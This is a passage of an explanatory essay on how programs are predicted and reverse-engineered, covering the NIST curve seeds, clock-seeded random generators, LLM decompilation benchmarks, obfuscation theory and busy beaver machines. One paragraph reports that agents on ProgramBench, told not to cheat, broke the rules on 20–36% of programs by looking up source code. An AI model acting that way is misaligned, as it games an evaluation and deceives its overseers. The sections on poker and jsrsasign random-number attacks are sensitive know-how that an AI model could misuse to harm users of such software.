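The same procedure also accounts for five more seeds in an earlier industry standard, two from the P-192 run and three from a run that started on 15 May 1997. But Valsorda's version finds 21 seeds that meet all the known conditions, and only ten of them were ever published. In the P-256 run, for example, the original program went past the 876th candidate, even though it gives a suitable curve. Valsorda considered whether the test for suitable curves had used up some of the generator's output, but the gaps are irregular. He also considered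 a bug that gave the wrong answer half the time. Neither explanation has been confirmed.

The reverse engineering is therefore incomplete. Someone who had Valsorda's program in August 1997 and knew the starting time could have listed every candidate in advance, but would still have named the wrong seed for P-256. Antipov also mentions that the seed of B-163 remains unexplained, as does the choice of base point (the point where the additions begin) for every P curve except P-192.

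The recovery did establish that the NSA had few seeds to choose from. Two cryptographers had described a way to reach a hypothetical class of weak curves, but it required a choice of about 10²¹ seeds (70 bits). Valsorda calculates that an agency free to pick any second in 1997–98, and any of the first sixteen suitable candidates, would have had only about a billion (barely 30 bits). He concluded that a deliberate backdoor was out of the question and said he would now recommend the NIST curves over their main rival.

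That recommendation now looks unwise, because a curve with an innocent origin can still be weak. In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms. A blog post, int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), collects second-hand reports that P-256 is among them, although no public paper gives details. If the reports are right, the weakness does not depend on how the seed was picked.

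### Other generators that started from a clock

Programmers often started random number generators from the clock, and this had cost people money before. In 1999 a group of software security specialists looked at PlanetPoker, a website where people played Texas Hold'em for real money. *How we Learned to Cheat in Online Poker*, by Arkin, Hill and colleagues, explains how they exploited the site's shuffling program, which the software's makers had published to show that the game was fair.

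A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders. The program's generator had a 32-bit state, so it could produce at most 4.3 billion of them. It took its starting value from the number of milliseconds since midnight, which cut the total to 86.4 million. By synchronising their own clock with the server's, the specialists reduced this to around 200,000, few enough for a home computer to check during a hand.

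In Texas Hold'em a player sees two cards of their own and then three on the table. If the player knows the positions of these five in the pack, a wrong shuffle has about one chance in 312 million of matching them all. Of 200,000 possible shuffles, almost certainly only the right one will match, and from it the player can work out everyone else's cards and those still to come. Even if the clocks weren't synchronised and the player had to search the whole day, fewer than one wrong shuffle would match on average.

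The attackers here had the code, which Claude did not, but in both cases there were few enough possible starting states to search. A larger state would have prevented that kind of search, but it does not always prevent an attack. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-110HTZ5M · jsrsasign* reports a flaw in a JavaScript library for digital signatures that, when running on a server, drew its random values from the language's ordinary random function and the clock. That function has a state of 128 binary digits, far too many to find by trying every possibility. But its update rule is so simple that an attacker who sees a few outputs, leaked by any other code in the same process, can use a computer to solve for the state. The attacker can then run the generator backwards, narrow down when the library started, replay its random values and calculate the private key from a single signature.

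The method that recovered the NIST seeds worked only because the hidden state was short, the update rule had simple algebra, and the program was common enough for someone to think of it. If the NSA had run its clock times through a pseudorandom function with a random 128-digit key, nobody would have traced the seeds, and Solinas's joke would still be the best explanation of them.

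## Recovering how compiled and obfuscated programs work

Claude had to reconstruct the seed program from its outputs because nobody outside the NSA had the program itself. Customers of commercial software usually have the whole program on their own machines and can run it as often as they like, but only in compiled form, as a long string of instructions for the processor. This is code access, and it makes replay easy. How hard it is to work out how the program produces its behaviour depends on what information the compiler discarded and whether the author wanted to hide anything.

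### What a compiler throws away

Most such programs begin as text in a language such as C. A short function called decode6, from a public collection of test functions named ExeBench, makes a convenient example. It deals with a grid whose columns form bands, each six columns wide except the last, which takes whatever columns remain. Given the number v of a cell, it works out the cell's column x and row y. With clearer names than the original's, it looks like this:

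```
/* find column x and row y of cell number v */
void decode6(long v, long width, long height, long *x, long *y) {
    long band = v / (6 * height), last = (width - 4) / 6, columns = 6;
    if (band >= last) { band = last; columns = width - 6 * last; }
    long rest = v - 6 * height * band;
    *x = 6 * band + rest % columns;
    *y = height - 1 - rest / columns;
}
```

In C, dividing whole numbers drops the remainder, and % gives only the remainder. In a grid of 16 columns and 8 rows, a full band holds 48 cells, so for cell 100 `band` is 2. `last` is also 2, so the cell is in the last band, which has 16 − 12 = 4 columns. The two earlier bands hold 96 cells, leaving a `rest` of 4, so the cell is in column 12 and row 6.

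The compiler drops the comment and the names inside the function because the processor doesn't need them. It also drops most information about types, since a processor keeps numbers and memory addresses in the same kind of register, with no label to tell them apart. The `if` becomes a comparison followed by a jump. A compiler that optimises for speed also replaces slow operations with faster ones. Instead of dividing by 6 to find `last`, it typically multiplies by 3,074,457,345,618,258,603 (2⁶⁴/6, rounded up) and keeps the upper half of the product, so the 6 no longer appears in that step.

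A decompiler tries to reverse all this. Abusabha and Hwang (2026), in *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*, trace the idea back to Maurice Halstead's work in the 1960s and describe the stages of a modern decompiler. Applied to decode6, they are roughly these:

1. The decompiler splits the bytes into instructions and translates them into a simpler notation that is the same for every type of processor.
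2. It cuts the instructions into blocks wherever there is a jump, and draws a graph of which block can follow which. In decode6 the graph forks once and joins up again.
3. It follows each value from register to register and merges the pieces into variables. It also recognises common compiler tricks, so it can turn the strange multiplication back into a division by 6.
4. It infers types from use. The function writes its results to the places given by its last two arguments, so these must be addresses.
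5. It turns the fork back into an `if` and prints the result as C.

The arithmetic survives, but a typical line might now be `*a4 = 6 * v6 + v8 % v7`. Where a decompiler can't determine something, it prints a placeholder, such as `undefined4` for four bytes of unknown type. In a note in *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram describes decompilation as deducing higher-level purposes from lower-level steps. He thinks this is normally reliable only if the compiler translated the program fairly directly, without extensively rearranging it.

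### Behaviour, readability and intent

People who reverse-engineer a program may want code that behaves the same, code that a person can read, or the author's intent. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the others. An exact copy of the compiled file behaves correctly but is unreadable, and a readable version may do the wrong thing. Even code that is both correct and readable may not reveal the author's intent. A reader can work out from the arithmetic of decode6 that the last band always has at least four columns, but not why its author wanted that. Similarly, Valsorda's reconstruction of the seed program lists the suitable seeds but doesn't explain why the NSA passed over some of them.

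Researchers mostly measure how decompiled code behaves, in two steps that *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026) defines. The recompilation rate is the share of decompiled code that a compiler accepts, and the re-executability rate is the share that also runs and gives the expected outputs on a set of tests. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) scores readability separately from both, using 640 compiled files built from 240 functions with different compilers, optimisation settings and processors.

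A much stricter standard requires the recovered source to compile to a byte-for-byte copy of the original file. Abusabha and Hwang report that one group of researchers calls this "perfect decompilation". It is perfect only for behaviour, because names in the source can change, for example from `band` to `banana`, without changing the compiled file.

Enthusiasts who recover the source of old video games work to this standard and also try to get closer to the author's original code. Willison (2025), in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, quotes the programmer Chris Lewis, who was decompiling the 1999 Nintendo 64 game Snowboard Kids 2. Lewis thinks a good match should also look like something a developer of that era would plausibly have written. He had written in an earlier post, *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, that relying solely on an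 AI agent "won't get you far". By the later post that Willison links to, Claude was decompiling functions by itself, with instructions to give up if ten attempts brought no progress. The newer of two Claude models matched five of seven functions that had been too difficult for the other. Another enthusiast, gambiconf, describes in *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* how he used Claude to recover matching source for 51% of a 2001 Game Boy Advance game.

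### How well language models decompile

Language models can take over a decompiler's whole job, or tidy up the output of a conventional one. *SK2Decompile* (2025) presents a model of the second kind and compares it with three others on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The percentages are re-executability rates at four levels of compiler optimisation:

| Model | None | Light | Medium | Heavy | Average |
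|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK2Decompile | 87 | 71 | 61 | 58 | 69 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 61 | 50 | 50 | 57 |
| LLM4Decompile | 67 | 37 | 34 | 28 | 42 |
| Idioms | 71 | 25 | 12 | 11 | 30 |

The figures drop from left to right, as Wolfram's remark would suggest. But Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026) found in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* that the tests miss errors, so even the best of these figures are too high. They used a fuzzer, a tool that keeps varying a program's inputs to reach code it has not yet run, and compared each decompiled function with the original on the inputs it found.

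One of their examples is decode6, whose ten tests never reach the last band. SK2Decompile's version passed all ten, but it uses a single variable for both the fixed width of 6 and the width of the last band. For cell 100 in the 16-by-8 grid, it gives column 8 and row −2, which does not exist. It agreed with the original on 70 of 100 generated inputs. LLM4Decompile's version also passed the ten tests but agreed on only 66 inputs, because it had replaced a division with a multiplication that overflows on very large grids. The plain output of two conventional decompilers, Ghidra and Hex-Rays, agreed on all 100.

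Across three collections of functions that come with tests, 4.9% of the decompiled versions that passed every supplied test still behaved differently on some other input. The problem was worse with 291 functions from real software libraries. Ghidra's output compiled for 75% of them and matched the original's behaviour for 74%. After LLM4Decompile rewrote this output, 90% compiled but only 62% matched. The rewriting often replaced a placeholder with an invented type, field or function call. Among the versions that compiled, 53% of those with such inventions behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of those without.

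This matters to anyone looking for security flaws in decompiled code. In another set of 287 functions with known flaws, 25 of LLM4Decompile's versions did not crash on the input that crashed the original. Someone who tested only the recovered code would have missed those flaws.

The true error rates may be higher because tests can't cover every input. The three inputs of decode6 alone have 2¹⁹² possible combinations, and Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that can always decide whether any two programs behave alike. The rates also depend heavily on what is being decompiled. Liu and colleagues placed single functions inside a ready-made test program, while *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation* (2026) reports that only 13.9% of 19,625 decompiled C programs compiled again. The rate was about 18% for each of three general-purpose language models and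 0.9% for LLM4Decompile, and none of Ghidra's 213 programs compiled.

### Rebuilding whole programs without reading them

If only behaviour matters, an agent (a language model that can run commands on a computer) may not need to read the compiled code. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 200 programs that they could run but not read, along with the user documentation and no internet connection. For each program, the agent had to write a new one with the same behaviour, in any language. This is Turing's challenge, except that the agent has documentation and nobody designed the programs to be hard to work out. They range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter, with a median of 8,635 lines of code. The agent succeeds only if its program passes every hidden test, and there are typically 770 tests per program.

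In the first ProgramBench results, published on 6 May 2026, none of the nine models tested had fully rebuilt a program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Within a week, Lieret (2026) announced in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that GPT-5.5 had fully rebuilt one of the programs at each of two settings for how long it reasons. It wrote one version in C and the other in Python. None of the 200 original programs is in Python, so the Python version reproduced the original's behaviour without recovering its source code. The tests can confirm only the behaviour they cover, and for the PHP interpreter they run about 62% of the lines of code.

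More computing power helps with this task, up to a point. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on the same 200 programs, mainly using GPT-5.6 models. The teams scored higher but cost three to seven times as much. Extra agents were most useful before the team wrote any code, when they could divide up trying inputs and recording what the program did. A team that divided only this stage scored as well as one that divided all the work, at half the cost. The gains levelled off with more than four agents writing or checking the code.

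Outside knowledge can give an agent an advantage with even less effort. When Yang and colleagues allowed internet access but told the agents not to cheat, a panel of language models judged that three of the stronger agents had broken the rules on 20% to 36% of the programs, mostly by looking up the original source code.

### Puzzles that hide a password

Some programmers do design their programs to resist analysis. Crackmes are small puzzle programs, written for practice, that accept only the right password, file or serial number. For *CrackMeBench*, David and Gervais (2026) generated twelve crackmes, each from 17 to 54 lines of source code. They gave agents the compiled program, standard analysis tools, five minutes and three attempts. An agent succeeded if the program accepted its answer. If the answer was a serial number generator, it also had to work for user names the agent had not seen.

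GPT-5.5 solved eleven of the twelve puzzles, Claude Opus 4.7 seven and Kimi K2 five. Six of the puzzles used harder forms of obfuscation or computation, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them. One of the six contained branches that look as if they could go either way but always go the same way, and another kept its checks encrypted until the program ran. GPT-5.5 solved only three of eight puzzles by outside authors, even though solutions to some of them may be available online.

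Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, studied where agents get stuck. They gave nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families 88 challenges from hacking competitions, each a program with a hidden string to recover. They divided the work into eight stages, from identifying the file type to submitting the string. On hard challenges, the agents usually laid out the program's structure but failed to understand what it was doing. A larger budget or more reasoning effort turned few of these failures into successes.

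Differences between the tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with the gains from larger teams on ProgramBench. Rebuilding a program from its behaviour requires thousands of small observations that many agents can collect in parallel, whereas solving a puzzle may depend on recognising a single algorithm. The high scores should also be discounted somewhat for memorisation. In one of the two collections of challenges, models could reproduce hidden strings from the description alone, although they still solved most of the same challenges after Benkraouda and colleagues changed the names and wording.

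### Why no method can hide every program

The disguises in such puzzles are obstacles, but nobody has proved them secure. In 2001 Boaz Barak, Oded Goldreich and five other computer scientists looked for a guarantee of security. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010), the full version of their paper, defines an obfuscator as an efficient program O that turns any program P into a new program O(P) that behaves the same but is in some sense unintelligible.

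The strongest sense they consider is the virtual black box. It requires that whatever someone can efficiently work out from the scrambled code, they could also have worked out with black-box access. More exactly, for every efficient analyst A that reads the code and answers a yes-or-no question, there must be an efficient simulator S, limited to black-box access, such that

| Pr[A(O(P)) = yes] − Pr[S with black-box access to P = yes] | is negligible.

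With an obfuscator like this, a company could publish a scrambled program that encrypts with a secret key, and anyone could use it without learning the key.

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for all programs. The idea is to write a program that gives up a secret when someone feeds it its own code. In a simplified version, program P contains three random values of 128 binary digits each, α, β and s, and treats an input x as follows:

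- If x is α, it replies β.
- If x is the code of a program that replies β when given α, it replies s.
- Otherwise it replies 0.

An observer with black-box access will almost certainly see only zeros. To get any other reply, the observer must guess α or write a program that happens to give β. An observer who had made a billion attempts a second since the beginning of the universe would still have less than a one in a hundred billion chance of having succeeded.

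Someone who has the program's code can give it to the program as input. The program then outputs s, because the code it received outputs β when given α. This works however thoroughly an obfuscator has scrambled P, because O(P) must behave exactly like P, both when it receives the input and when it is the input. The analyst therefore gets information from O(P) that no simulator could get, without having to understand the code.

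The simplified version assumes that a program can accept an input of any length. A circuit accepts only a fixed number of digits, too few to hold its own description. Barak and colleagues solved this problem with a circuit that outputs α in encrypted form and can also calculate with the encrypted digits. Anyone who has the code can then work through the circuit one elementary operation at a time, without having to enter the whole description.

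The theorem concerns contrived programs, and it leaves open whether an obfuscator could protect many useful ones. A password check is the standard example of a program that can be protected, given suitable assumptions about hash functions. The program stores only a hash, which is a scrambled version of the password, then hashes whatever the user enters and compares the two. Anyone can read how it works, but the only known way to find a well-chosen random password is to keep guessing. The combination lock with 40 binary digits would take 70,000 years to open from outside at two seconds a digit. If it were written as a program of this kind, someone with the code could skip the delay and try all the combinations in about 18 minutes at a billion a second. A random password of 128 binary digits would still take far too long to guess.

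### A weaker guarantee for every program

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which applies to two programs of the same size that give the same output on every input. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) states the condition that, after obfuscation, no efficient test can tell which of the two was the original, except with a negligible advantage. For example, if one program doubles a number by adding it to itself and another of the same size multiplies it by two, the obfuscated code does not reveal which method the original used.

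With unlimited time, it is easy to hide how a program was written. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) repeats a method from the original paper on indistinguishability obfuscation, which is to list all circuits of the same size in alphabetical order and output the first one with the same behaviour. The result depends only on the program's behaviour and size, so it contains no trace of how the author wrote it. For any circuit of useful size, the search would take far too long to finish.

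Indistinguishability obfuscation does not guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden. If a program prints its password in reply to some obvious input, every equivalent program does too, so the obfuscator cannot hide it. If P equals NP, the search in the alphabetical method becomes feasible, so indistinguishability obfuscation certainly exists. But in that case pseudorandom generators do not exist, and the secrets people would want to protect with obfuscation are easy to find.

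This guarantee is still worth having. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) cites a result by Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum that, for efficient obfuscators, it is equivalent to the best guarantee possible. Suppose some program Q behaves like P, has the same size and hides a certain secret. Anyone who has Q can obfuscate it, so the obfuscated Q reveals no more than Q does. But nobody can tell the obfuscated Q from the obfuscated P, so the obfuscated P must hide the secret too. The programmer does not need to know Q, or even whether it exists.

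For years the proposed constructions relied on new mathematical assumptions, and researchers broke many of them. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) gave a construction for all circuits from four assumptions that other cryptographers had already studied. The first is that certain problems are hard on elliptic curves with a special operation called a pairing. The second is that systems of linear equations are hard to solve when every equation contains a small error, and the third is that they are hard to solve when a small fraction of the equations are completely wrong. The fourth is that there are pseudorandom generators so simple that each output digit depends on only a fixed number of seed digits. All four must hold even against attackers with somewhat more than polynomial computing time. Jain, Lin and Sahai later gave a construction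 that doesn't need the second assumption.

None of these assumptions has been proved, and a large quantum computer would break the one about pairings. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption* lists several alternatives intended to be secure against quantum computers, one of which depends on a newly proposed problem called Equivocal LWE.

In theory, obfuscation has become much more efficient. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, the size of the obfuscated program in one early line of work grew as the 10.92th power of the original formula's size s, and a later improvement reduced this to s⁵. Leaving out constant factors, the obfuscated version of a formula with 1,000 operations would have shrunk from about 6 × 10³² to 10¹⁵. In a 2025 construction, the size grows only slightly faster than linearly with the size of the circuit plus the length of a proof that the two programs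 being compared are equivalent. Another 2025 proposal, Diamond iO, replaces computationally heavy repeated encryption with simpler matrix operations. However, the factors that these growth rates leave out can be enormous. Companies that want to protect ordinary software still use informal scrambling of the sort found in crackmes.

### A program with a message nobody can find

A very small program illustrates what this would mean for reverse engineering. Let G be a pseudorandom generator that stretches 128 bits into 256. A programmer picks a random seed s, calculates y = G(s), and writes a program that contains y and a message m. Given an input x, the program returns m if G(x) = y, and 0 otherwise. The programmer then obfuscates the program and publishes it.

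Anyone who knows s can get the message, but to everyone else the program is indistinguishable from one that replies 0 to every input. The argument takes three steps:

1. Replace y with 256 random digits. Nobody can tell the difference, because a test that could do so would also tell the output of G from random digits.
2. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible values of y, and G can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of them. A random y is therefore almost certainly impossible to reach, in which case the program replies 0 to everything.
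3. It now behaves exactly like a program of the same size that contains no message at all. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that no efficient test can tell those two apart.

Ordinary encryption, which needs only a pseudorandom generator, would keep the message itself secret. But anyone reading the code would still see that it contained an encrypted message and what would unlock it. The obfuscation hides this too, so an analyst with the complete code cannot find out whether the program ever does anything.

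Obfuscation does not interfere with replay, because it has to preserve the program's behaviour. A predictor with unlimited time could find the message by trying all 2¹²⁸ seeds. But if the assumptions are right, no predictor with feasible computing power can find it, whatever its advantage in speed or skill. In that case, Claim 2, that a more powerful program can reverse-engineer any deterministic program, is false for any power a real program could have, even if the predictor has all of the code.

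## Busy beavers, tiny programs that resist prediction

The programs in compiled files and crackmes were hard to work out because a compiler had discarded information or an author had hidden it. Nobody knows whether some much smaller programs will ever stop, even though their complete code fits on one line and they have no input or secret key. These programs come from the busy beaver game, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962 and which uses a very simple kind of computer, the Turing machine.

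### A two-state machine by hand

A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1, and a head that is over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a few states. For each state and each digit under the head, an instruction gives the digit to write, the direction to move and the next state. Brubaker, in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, notes that a suitable Turing machine can do anything an ordinary program can, though very inefficiently. Here is a machine with two states, A and B:

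| State | If the cell contains 0 | If the cell contains 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | stop |

In the busy beaver game every machine starts in state A on a tape of 0s. The bold digit marks the cell under the head:

| Steps taken | Tape | State |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 **0** 0 | A |
| 1 | 0 0 1 **0** | B |
| 2 | 0 0 **1** 1 | A |
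| 3 | 0 **0** 1 1 | B |
| 4 | **0** 1 1 1 | A |
| 5 | 1 **1** 1 1 | B |

At the sixth step the machine reads a 1 in state B and stops.

The machine runs for ever if one instruction is changed so that, on reading a 1 in state A, it writes a 0, moves right and stays in A. After four steps the tape is blank again and the machine is back in state A, two cells to the right of where it began. It must then keep repeating those four steps, so the first four are enough to predict everything it will ever do.

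### The longest run that ends

Radó asked how long an n-state machine can run on a blank tape if it does eventually stop. The answer, S(n), is the nth busy beaver number. S(1) is 1, and Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, give the next four:

| States | Possible machines | Machines to settle | S(n), in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,561 | 61 | 6 |
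| 3 | 4,826,809 | 5,417 | 21 |
| 4 | 6,975,757,441 | 858,909 | 107 |
| 5 | 16,679,880,978,201 | 181,385,789 | 47,176,870 |

The third column is much smaller than the second because most of the possible machines are duplicates. The researchers started from an empty table and filled in an instruction only when the running machine needed it, so they treated machines that differed only in unused instructions as one. They also skipped duplicates that differed only in the names of their states.

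Once someone knows S(n), they can tell whether any n-state machine will stop by running it for S(n) steps. Any five-state machine that is still running after 47,176,870 steps will run forever, and an ordinary computer can run that many steps in about a second. But no program can calculate S(n) for every n, because it could then tell whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

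### How the five-state value was proved

In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps. To show that it holds the record, someone had to prove that every other five-state machine either stops sooner or never stops. In 1990, Allen Brady, who had proved the four-state value, predicted that nobody would ever prove this.

In 2022 Tristan Stérin set up a website, bbchallenge.org, where volunteers could work on the problem together. Most had no academic post, and some were anonymous. They wrote programs called deciders, each of which either determines whether a given machine stops or returns no answer. Together with individual proofs, the deciders showed whether each of the 181,385,789 machines stops.

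The simplest decider runs a machine for a limited time and looks for a loop, like the four-step loop above. Blanchard and colleagues report that 97% of the machines either stopped or were found to loop during this test. Another six million needed a cleverer argument. For example, suppose a machine sweeps back and forth along an unbroken row of 1s, adds a 1 at each end, and would stop only if it found a gap. It never repeats, because the row keeps growing. But the blank starting tape has no gap, and no instruction makes one, so the machine cannot stop. The deciders look for a set of tapes and head positions with the same three properties: it includes the start, no step leads out of it, and the machine doesn't stop anywhere in it.

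Of the remaining 220 machines, 183 stopped after long runs, and 24 behaved like machines that the researchers had already resolved. The other 13 needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, runs chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop. No computer could simulate that many steps one at a time, so the proof had to skip nearly all of them.

In spring 2024 an anonymous contributor, mxdys, released a complete proof in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Coq verifies that the deciders are correct and then runs them on every machine, which takes 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A sceptic who trusts Coq only needs to read the 121-line file that states the theorem and its definitions. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), the researchers' monthly newsletter, reports that Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate most of the proof into Lean, another proof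 checker. The last piece of the translation followed on 25 July 2026.

The record machine is also easier to predict than its running time suggests. Brubaker describes a short arithmetic rule that Pascal Michel proved equivalent to the machine in 1993. In this rule, x starts at 0, and each new value depends on the remainder when x is divided by 3. If the remainder is 0, x becomes (5x + 18)/3. If it is 1, x becomes (5x + 22)/3. If it is 2, the calculation stops. The values are 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114 and so on up to 12,284, which leaves a remainder of 2. Fourteen calculations replace more than 47 million steps, and accompanying formulas give the exact number.

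### Six states and Antihydra

With six states the numbers become absurd. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the best lower bound for S(6) comes from a machine that mxdys found in June 2025:

S(6) > 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8

Here 10↑↑8 means a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the ten below it. The number 10↑↑10↑↑8 is a tower of 10↑↑8 tens, and the bound is a tower of 10↑↑10↑↑8 tens. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) calls it physically impossible to write out such numbers in standard notation. Yet mathematicians know that this machine stops, which they could only have learned from a shortcut, since no replay would ever reach the end.

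Antihydra, a six-state machine that mxdys singled out in June 2024, has an even simpler rule. It starts with x = 8 and repeatedly replaces x with 3x/2 if x is even, or (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd. It stops if the odd values so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135.

The rule resembles the one in the Collatz problem, which halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. According to the Collatz conjecture, every positive whole number eventually leads to 1. Brubaker stresses that neither problem is known to imply the other, although a technique that solved one would probably help with the other.

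It is convenient to keep a score that starts at 0, rises by 2 for every even value and drops by 1 for every odd value. Antihydra stops if the score ever reaches −1. If odd and even values came up like heads and tails, the probability P(n) of eventually reaching −1 from a score of n would satisfy

P(n) = ½P(n − 1) + ½P(n + 2)

The solution is P(n) = 0.618ⁿ⁺¹, where 0.618 stands for (√5 − 1)/2. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* reports a simulation that applied the rule 2³⁸ times (about 275 billion), after which the score was above 2³⁷. From there, the chance of ever stopping would be less than 1 in 10 to the power of 28 billion.

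This is an excellent forecast, but it isn't a proof. The values only look like coin tosses, and Blanchard and colleagues warn that a bad probability model can make a machine seem certain to stop even when it has been proved to run for ever. They also mention another six-state machine. It is completely deterministic and its code is public, but the best available forecast gave it a 3/5 chance of running for ever and a 2/5 chance of stopping.

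Antihydra was still unsolved in late November 2026, even though AI systems, alone or with people, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November (Binder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026). AI has also sped up work on six-state machines. The number of undecided machines, not counting equivalent ones, fell from 1,214 in February 2026 to 608 on 30 October. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) gives AI solvers much of the credit for the especially fast drop in September.

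*At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on Google's Gemini models that reverse-engineers such machines. It runs a machine, looks for patterns on the tape and guesses an arithmetic rule without reading the machine's instructions. It then proves in Lean that the rule is exact. The system found and proved rules resembling Collatz's for eleven six-state machines that nobody had analysed. These rules explain how the machines behave, but nobody yet knows whether any of the eleven stops.

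### Machines that encode famous problems

Larger machines can encode questions that mathematicians were already asking. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that checks one even number after another and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, so it stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. A 744-state machine does the same for the Riemann hypothesis, and in September 2026 Joseph Shunia presented one with 120 states. The proof of the hypothesis two months later established that neither machine will ever stop. Until then, someone with the full code and an enormous computer could have watched either machine for years without learning whether it would stop.

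A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If the axioms are consistent, the machine never stops, but Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that proving that it never stops requires assumptions beyond ZF. Most mathematicians trust the axioms, so they would confidently predict that the machine runs for ever. BusyBeaverWiki reports that in September 2026 a Twitter user working with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra claimed to have found a machine with only 256 states whose halting can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms, but a computer-checked proof was still in progress.

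### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can predict its outcome faster than running it. His main examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that all change together by a fixed rule. In the automaton called Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1, and otherwise becomes 0. If the first row contains a single 1, the row after 1,024 steps has just two 1s, each 1,024 cells from where the first one was. The same pattern holds for every power of two, so anyone can write down that row without computing the 1,023 rows in between.

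Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. If a cell and its right neighbour are both 0, the cell next takes its left neighbour's value, and otherwise it takes the opposite of that value. Wolfram found no such pattern in the middle column, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether the work needed to find the column's nth cell must grow at least in proportion to n.

Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, note that Wolfram's book gives no exact definition of computational irreducibility. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later proposed one. Roughly, a function f is irreducible if every efficient Turing machine that calculates f(n) must also calculate f(1) through f(n − 1). It is unclear how many functions meet this condition.

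No program can decide for every program whether it stops. Krumm and Müller cite an argument by Seth Lloyd that any general method for finding out whether a decision-maker will decide within time T, and what it will decide, must sometimes take longer than T. These proved results cover only general methods, so a predictor could still be much faster for one particular program, or even for most. Wolfram's broader claim, that irreducibility is common and that human brains probably have it, remains a conjecture.

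The busy beaver results should make people cautious about that conjecture, because very long runs have often turned out to have shortcuts. Antihydra has two. The first is to apply the rule instead of running the original Turing machine, since the first 2³⁸ applications replace something like 10 to the power of 97 billion of the machine's steps. The second is to apply the rule many times at once. If x = 2ᵗq + r, then t applications turn x into 3ᵗq plus the result of applying the rule t times to r. For example, 27 is 4 × 6 + 3. Two applications turn 3 into 4 and then 6, so they turn 27 into 9 × 6 + 6 = 60, which matches the sequence above. Greg Kuperberg's simulation code uses this shortcut repeatedly, and its running time grows almost in proportion to the number of applications, while the simple method's grows with the square of that number.

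So predicting a distant step of Antihydra doesn't require computing every step before it, and in that sense Antihydra is not irreducible. But nobody has found an argument that covers all its infinitely many steps at once.

### When predicting an agent means simulating it

Wolfram thought that irreducibility explains why human will appears free. In his view, the brain follows definite laws, but no one can find out what it will do any faster than by waiting for it to act. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that a will can appear free without being free. Krumm and Müller accept the objection and try to describe something closer to actual freedom, which they call computational sourcehood.

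Their example is John Smith, an emotional cook who knows thousands of breakfast recipes. Suppose physics is deterministic and a machine scans his apartment one evening, including his brain. A computer locked in a safe then simulates the night and the following morning. In the morning, John remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. When someone opens the safe, they find that the computer predicted the same omelette.

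Krumm and Müller argue that John's freedom does not depend on whether the computer finished before or after breakfast, so they consider speed, the main concern of irreducibility, irrelevant. They ask whether the computer could have got the answer without containing anything that corresponded to John's memory of his wife. If it could, John would have reason to worry that his thoughts had nothing to do with his choice. If every successful simulation must contain a counterpart of those thoughts, the thoughts are the source of the choice. And if John *is* this pattern of thoughts, the simulation predicted him only by containing another version of him.

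Krumm and Müller conjecture that any universal computer, meaning one that can reproduce the output of every program, reproduces the output of most programs by some form of step-by-step simulation. Standard textbook designs work this way. But they could not settle the conjecture and had trouble even stating it exactly, partly because "most programs" may mean different programs for different universal computers.

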